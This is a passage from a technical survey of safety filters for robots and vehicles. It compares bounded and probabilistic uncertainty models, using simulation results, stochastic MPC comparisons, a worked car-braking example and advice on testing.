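| Original gatekeeper | 16% | 6.5 s | 0.015 s |
| DRS-gatekeeper | 96% | 7.5 s | 0.020 s |

The advantage is large, but the comparison counts a run as unsafe whenever either of the first two methods finds no solution. The predictive controller also had to use a linearized model. In addition, the shift had a random direction, which is milder than the steady push the ambiguity set allows.

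In other runs, with $\beta=0.01$ and permitted risks of 5, 10 and 50 percent, the vehicle failed 12, 20 and 88 percent of the time. Failure rates can exceed the permitted risk because the theorem's guarantee covers each of the filter's decisions separately, not the whole run. Cherenson and colleagues note that a guarantee for the run would require stricter limits at each step. With a permitted risk of 1 percent, the vehicle used its escape manoeuvre all the time and never reached the goal.

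They also simulated a Formula 1 car on the Barcelona circuit and an F-16 fighter jet in a narrow canyon, with 50 runs per setting. With errors taken from recorded laps, the filter raised the car's share of safe half laps from 76 to 92 percent and lowered its average speed only from 52.5 to 51.6 m/s. The jet's share of safe flights rose from 40 to 88 percent. Neither vehicle had a verified escape manoeuvre, so the guarantee covers only the simulated horizon, half a second for the car and 3.3 seconds for the jet.

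### Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

In all these methods, the designer must choose the permitted risk and the range of any bounded unknown. Liu and colleagues' method also requires a bound on how fast nearby paths separate, and Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan's method requires a suitable barrier function. A distributionally robust filter requires an estimated distribution, a measure of distance and a radius.

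The radius $\beta$ is the hardest of these to justify. Cherenson and colleagues assume in their theorem that it is known, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when it is not. Their filter uses only the product $L\beta$, so tuning $\beta$ means setting a safety distance by hand. For the racing car, $L=2$ and $\beta=0.25$ give a distance of half a metre. In the obstacle test with a permitted risk of 5 percent, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the share of safe runs from 92 to 96 percent and the time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

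Two related methods use control to limit the radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) adds an adaptive controller that keeps the machine's true state distribution within a stated distance of the planned one. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the same idea to certify a radius for the machine's motion without samples from its distribution. For the surroundings, such as moving obstacles, it calculates a second radius from the number of recorded samples. This calculation accounts for having too few samples, but not for conditions absent from the recordings.

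## Choosing an uncertainty model for a design problem

Whether to model uncertainty with a set, a distribution or both depends on what the machine does, where it works and how much harm a failure would cause. A designer can mostly settle the choice by answering a few questions before picking a filter.

### Questions to settle first

The more harm a failure would do, the lower the acceptable risk and the harder it is to verify by testing. If a machine completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Confirming a limit of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, while confirming a limit of one in a million takes about three million. For risks that small, the designer usually has to extrapolate from ordinary disturbances to extreme ones. A bounded disturbance set avoids this extrapolation, provided that the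 disturbances actually stay within the bound.

Real bounds come from physics or component limits, such as a motor's maximum torque. The largest value in a recording is not such a bound, because a later value can exceed it. If 99 recorded values and the next one are exchangeable, the next one has a 1 percent chance of being the largest of the 100.

Learning helps only with errors that repeat, such as those from friction in a joint. Other errors come from quantities that stay fixed during a job but differ between jobs, such as the weight and slipperiness of a box. A robot may be able to measure these before it commits to a plan. Johansson and colleagues give both quantities a probability distribution within fixed bounds and compute the average ratio of load to capacity at the riskiest moments of a plan. The ratio is never negative and reaches 1 at failure, so its average at each of these moments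 is at least the probability of failure at that moment. If the average is too high, the robot can make a safe probing movement to narrow the distribution, then check again.

Persistent errors add up while independent ones largely cancel, so a designer should check the recorded errors for long runs of the same sign before assuming independent noise. The recordings must come from conditions like those in which the machine will work.

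With a probabilistic model, the designer must also decide how long the guarantee has to last. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a limit on the risk per step does not automatically cover repeated operation. A machine that runs at 50 Hz for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, takes 360 million steps a year. If the steps are independent, keeping the yearly risk to 1 percent requires a risk per step of no more than about one in 36 billion.

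Finally, the actuators must be able to deliver the margin. If they cannot, the designer can make the safe set smaller, slow the machine down or fit a stronger motor. Switching to a probabilistic model also reduces the margin, but without evidence for the distribution, the switch is unjustified and only hides the fact that the motor is too weak.

| Features of the problem | Suitable model | What would void the guarantee |
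|---|---|---|
| Severe failures, a physical bound, enough actuator force | Bounded set | A disturbance outside the set |
| Minor failures, independent disturbances, plenty of representative data | Distribution, with a chance constraint over the whole job | Persistent errors or changed conditions |
| Error that repeats, such as joint friction | Learned correction with a bound on the residual | Wear, or states missing from the data |
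| Unknown constant plus sensor noise | Set for the constant, distribution for the noise | A constant outside its range |
| Good data, but somewhat different conditions in use | Set of distributions around the estimated one | A larger shift than the set allows |
| Widely varying conditions that the machine can recognise | A separate bounded set for each condition | Wrong recognition |

### The dispute over bounds and probabilities

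Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate when uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which should not damage valuables or bump into toddlers but can be allowed to fail occasionally. They argue that driving is different because a probabilistic assessment can miss dangerous events, many of which are rare precisely because they are extreme. A car could fail every time it meets a certain rare situation and still look safe on average. They link this problem to regulators' investigations of some automated driving systems.

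Mestres, Werner and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, writing that known hard bounds are uncommon in practice and lead to overly cautious designs. For example, the standard methods for estimating position describe the error with a distribution that has no largest value.

The best reply to Hsu and colleagues is that a robust guarantee is void once the true disturbance leaves the assumed set. The theorem then gives neither the probability of a failure nor its severity. If the bound came from recordings, the robust filter also has a failure probability, but an unstated one. A probabilistic guarantee can also hold when the assumed distribution is somewhat wrong. For example, the bound that Cosner and colleagues derived from Freedman's inequality holds for every distribution that respects its limits on the average, the variance and the largest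 one-step shortfall of $h$.

One argument for robust filters is that a generous bound on disturbances is often easier to establish than the probability of very rare ones. Such a bound also covers persistent errors, which a model with independent noise misses. It need not make the machine slow at its task because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, the task controller can optimize for likely disturbances while the filter guards against any disturbance within the bound.

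In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) reject both a single worst-case bound and a fully probabilistic model for cars. They examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye that uses Newtonian mechanics to calculate safe distances. A single worst case for all roads would have to cover icy hills, so it could require a gap of a kilometre on a summer day. Running probability distributions through the equations would give up much of the benefit of a formal proof. They also object to using "worst" cases that hold only with some probability, which they say "simply buries the problem".

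Advocates of bounded and probabilistic models partly have different machines in mind. The choice is fairly easy for a vacuum cleaner with months of data or a robot arm with a specified payload. It is hard when a machine's failures are severe and its disturbances have no known bound. Neither model solves that problem, and the designer is better off collecting more measurements or reducing the harm a failure would do, for instance by lowering the machine's speed.

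### Both approaches on the same system

Several papers on model predictive control (MPC) compare the two approaches directly, though they simulate linear systems and test complete controllers rather than add-on filters. *An Improved Constraint-Tightening Approach for Stochastic MPC* (2014) uses a model of a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another, in which one state variable must stay below a limit with at least 80 percent probability.

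| Controller | Violations |
|---|---|
| Optimal controller that ignores the limit | 100% in the first three steps |
| Robust | 0% |
| Stochastic, older method | 14.4% in the first six steps |
| Stochastic, new method | 20% in the first six steps |

The new method used all of the permitted risk and had the lowest running cost of the three predictive controllers. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) compares the size of the region of starting states that each controller can handle on the same kind of converter. The region for its stochastic method was 3.4 times as large as the region for the robust method.

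In *Adaptive MPC with Chance Constraints for FIR Systems* (2018), both controllers also had to learn the system's response while running. On identical disturbances, the stochastic controller had the lower cost. Its violation rate over 10,000 simulations was at most about 19 percent, against a permitted 30 percent. This controller combines the two approaches, because it enforces the chance constraint for every system model consistent with the data.

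Permitted risks of 20 or 30 percent are far too high for most safety filters, and the advantage of a probabilistic margin can disappear at lower ones. *An MPC approach to output-feedback control of stochastic linear discrete-time systems* (2014) gives formulas for a system with a single state, $x_{k+1}=ax_k+u_k+w_k$. If the noise $w_k$ has mean zero, variance $W$ and a largest value of $w_{\max}$, and each step may violate the limit with probability $p$, the margins are

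$$\text{robust: }\frac{w_{\max}}{1-a},\qquad \text{probabilistic: }\sqrt{\frac{W}{1-a^2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}} .$$

For $a=0.9$ and noise uniform between −1 and 1, they are as follows. The last column gives the approximate margin for a designer who knows the whole distribution.

| Permitted risk per step | Robust margin | Margin from mean and variance | Margin from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
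| 10% | 10 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 13.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 41.9 | 4.0 |

The margin computed from the mean and variance is larger than the worst-case margin when the risk is below about 1.7 percent, because the former has to cover every distribution with that mean and variance, including those with values far beyond ±1. A designer who knows the noise bound should therefore compute both margins and use the smaller one.

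Cosner and colleagues compare a worst-case bound with their probabilistic bound on the system $x_{k+1}=0.99x_k+d_k$, where $d_k$ lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero. Over 400 steps from $x=0$, the worst sequence takes the state to −98. With independent, uniform disturbances, the state's standard deviation is only about 4. Their probabilistic bound is much less conservative than the worst-case bound, though still well above the simulated failure rates. But a constant disturbance of −0.5, well inside the range, would take the state to −49. The worst-case bound is therefore roughly right for this system if the error persists, but too conservative if the error is independent from step to step.

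### One car, three designs

To compare the guarantees, suppose that the car braking for a wall from 20 m/s meets a friction coefficient below 0.45 in 1 percent of stops. A nominal design might use a coefficient of 0.8, a bounded design might allow for every value down to 0.3, and a probabilistic design might use the 1 percent quantile, 0.45.

| Design | Braking starts at | Guarantee | Impact speed at 0.3 | Impact speed at 0.2 |
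|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, 0.8 | 25.5 m | Stops if the coefficient is at least 0.8 | 15.8 m/s | 17.3 m/s |
| Probabilistic, 0.45 | 45 m | Stops in 99% of cases, if conditions match the data | 11.5 m/s | 14.9 m/s |
| Bounded, down to 0.3 | 68 m | Stops whenever the coefficient is at least 0.3 | 0 m/s | 11.5 m/s |

The last two designs use the same formula, $v^2/(2\mu g)$, and differ only in where the coefficient comes from. Calling the probabilistic design robust for every coefficient down to 0.45 would be true, but would leave out the 1 percent chance of a lower coefficient. The bounded design doesn't cover every case either, since the coefficient on ice can be far below 0.3. With a coefficient of 0.2, the car would have to start braking 102 m from the wall. Koopman and colleagues allow for braking as weak as 0.05 g on ice, which would require about 408 m.

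A 99 percent guarantee can also hold on average over a year but be useless on the days when friction is low. Suppose 1,000 cars in one town each brake as late as the filter allows at one stop a day. A 1 percent risk means about 3,650 failed stops a year. If the failures were independent, there would be around ten every day. If ice that covers the whole town is the only cause of low friction, there are none on most days and 1,000 on each of three or four icy days, which gives the same annual average.

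Real ice is patchier, but accident figures show that accidents are strongly concentrated on icy roads. *Ajokeliin liittyvä riski* (Malmivuo and Kärki, 2002), a report for the Finnish National Road Administration, puts the accident risk on icy main roads near the coast at 30 to 50 times the risk on dry, bare roads. It also cites a Swedish estimate of only 8 times. If 1 percent of driving were on ice, those ratios would put between 7 and 34 percent of accidents there.

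These figures reflect how people drive as well as how slippery the road is. *Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety* explains that drivers adjust to the conditions, which makes the effect of friction hard to isolate. Several studies found that risk rises dramatically on bare roads, wet or dry, when friction falls below certain thresholds, but the estimates for winter are few and unreliable.

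A better probabilistic requirement would be 99 percent safety on icy days and on dry days separately. The car then has to detect which kind of day it is.

### Stating the operating conditions

Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions in which a vehicle must work safely its *operational design domain*. The disturbance model is part of this domain, so a guarantee should include it along with the permitted speeds, loads, surfaces and weather. A probabilistic guarantee should also include the period it covers and the source of its data. Kim asks authors to specify the safe set, the states for which they claim safety, and whether the claim holds continuously or only when the filter samples.

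For the braking car, specifying only "a friction coefficient of at least 0.3" could be dangerous, because on a 10 percent downhill slope the stopping distance at 0.3 rises from 68 to about 102 m. Koopman and colleagues list other conditions that can break a braking guarantee, such as overheated or wet brakes, a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip, and a surface that changes during the stop.

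Their solution is to divide the operating domain into many smaller ones, each with its own bounds and proof. They calculate the safe gap between two cars, both travelling at 25 m/s, for different braking abilities. If the car in front brakes at no more than 1 g and the car behind at no less than 0.6 g, the gap is 40.5 m. If the car behind is on ice and might manage only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m. With separate domains, the car behind can keep the short gap on dry roads and the long one on ice.

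Within each domain the guarantee is robust, and only the choice of domain is probabilistic. In the town with the icy days, suppose the cars fail to recognise ice in one of every thousand icy stops. The overall risk is then one in 100,000 per stop, and even on an icy day it is only 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the bounds within each domain are correct and that the recognition errors are not concentrated on a few days.

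Koopman and colleagues consider a separate domain worthwhile only if it shortens the gap in a common situation and the car can detect when it applies. The car might occasionally brake gently to test its brakes, or switch to the icy domain before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. Weather reports and messages from other vehicles can inform the choice even if they are not completely reliable. The remaining risk lies in switching between domains, and the paper does not cover the mathematics of that step.

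It also suggests starting cautiously, with vehicles limited to less than 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions. At that speed, a car stops in less than 8 m when the friction coefficient is 0.2. The manufacturer can then add higher-speed domains one at a time as it validates them.

### Testing an uncertainty model

A filter can fail because it mishandles a disturbance that its model includes or because the real disturbance is not in the model, and these two faults need different tests.

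To find the first kind, the tester has to apply disturbances at the edge of the disturbance set, because random ones rarely stay there for long. If the pendulum's disturbance torque is drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4 N·m, 50 times a second, it will almost never stay above 0.3 N·m for a full second. Constant torques at the limit, and reversals near the edge of the safe set, are much harder tests. For complicated machines, a learned opponent can search for the worst pushes. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) uses one that applies forces of up to 30 N anywhere on the body of a simulated Unitree Go2, which has to jump across a 25 cm gap.

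The tester finds the second kind by comparing every recorded model error with the bound and counting the breaches. A single genuine breach shows that a bounded set is wrong, even if the machine stayed safe. A 95 percent interval should miss about 50 times in 1,000 steps, so 100 misses would be a clear warning. Fifty misses in a row would also be a warning, because they suggest a persistent error. The e-value method described earlier can do this counting continuously while the machine runs.

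Hardware tests should deliberately vary friction by using different surfaces, tyres, temperatures and loads, and some should go beyond the assumed range to show how the machine fails. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, in *Gameplay Filters*, tested a robust filter on two kinds of four-legged robot, under tugs from people and on terrain the model did not include. *MAGICS* (2024) describes a filter for the Go2 that was trained against forces of up to 50 N. The robot stayed up when a person tugged it for 25 seconds with peaks above 120 N, while a robot with an older filter fell at a lower peak force. This suggests that a robust filter can withstand larger forces than it was designed for, but hand tugs are hard to repeat exactly and a peak may last only a moment. Neither test separates the effect of friction from that of other disturbances.

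The number of successful trials also limits what a test can show. Kim writes that even a million do not prove that a system will always stay in its safe set, and that demonstrations typically have 10 to 100. By the rule given above, 100 successful trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent.

It helps to test exactly what a theorem proves. Cherenson and colleagues prove that each plan their filter certifies meets the permitted risk with 90 percent confidence. To check this, they estimated the true risk of every candidate plan from 10,000 simulated runs and then let the filter choose 100 times. Its choice met the limit in 94 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the settings. This supports the claim about single decisions, but the risk over a whole run would need a separate test.

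A violation rate alone can mislead. When Cherenson and colleagues varied the permitted risk, their filter had its best safety rate, 96 percent, at the setting where the vehicle never reached its goal. A low intervention rate can also mislead. The original gatekeeper used its escape manoeuvre only 3 percent of the time but was unsafe in most runs. *Winning a Won Game* avoids this problem by reporting three rates: how often the robot avoided failure, how often it reached the far side, and how often it did so and then stayed safe.

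Test reports should also give the number of steps at which the filter found no valid command, and what the machine did at those steps. Some implementations relax the constraint and continue, so the run may end without a violation even though the guarantee no longer held.
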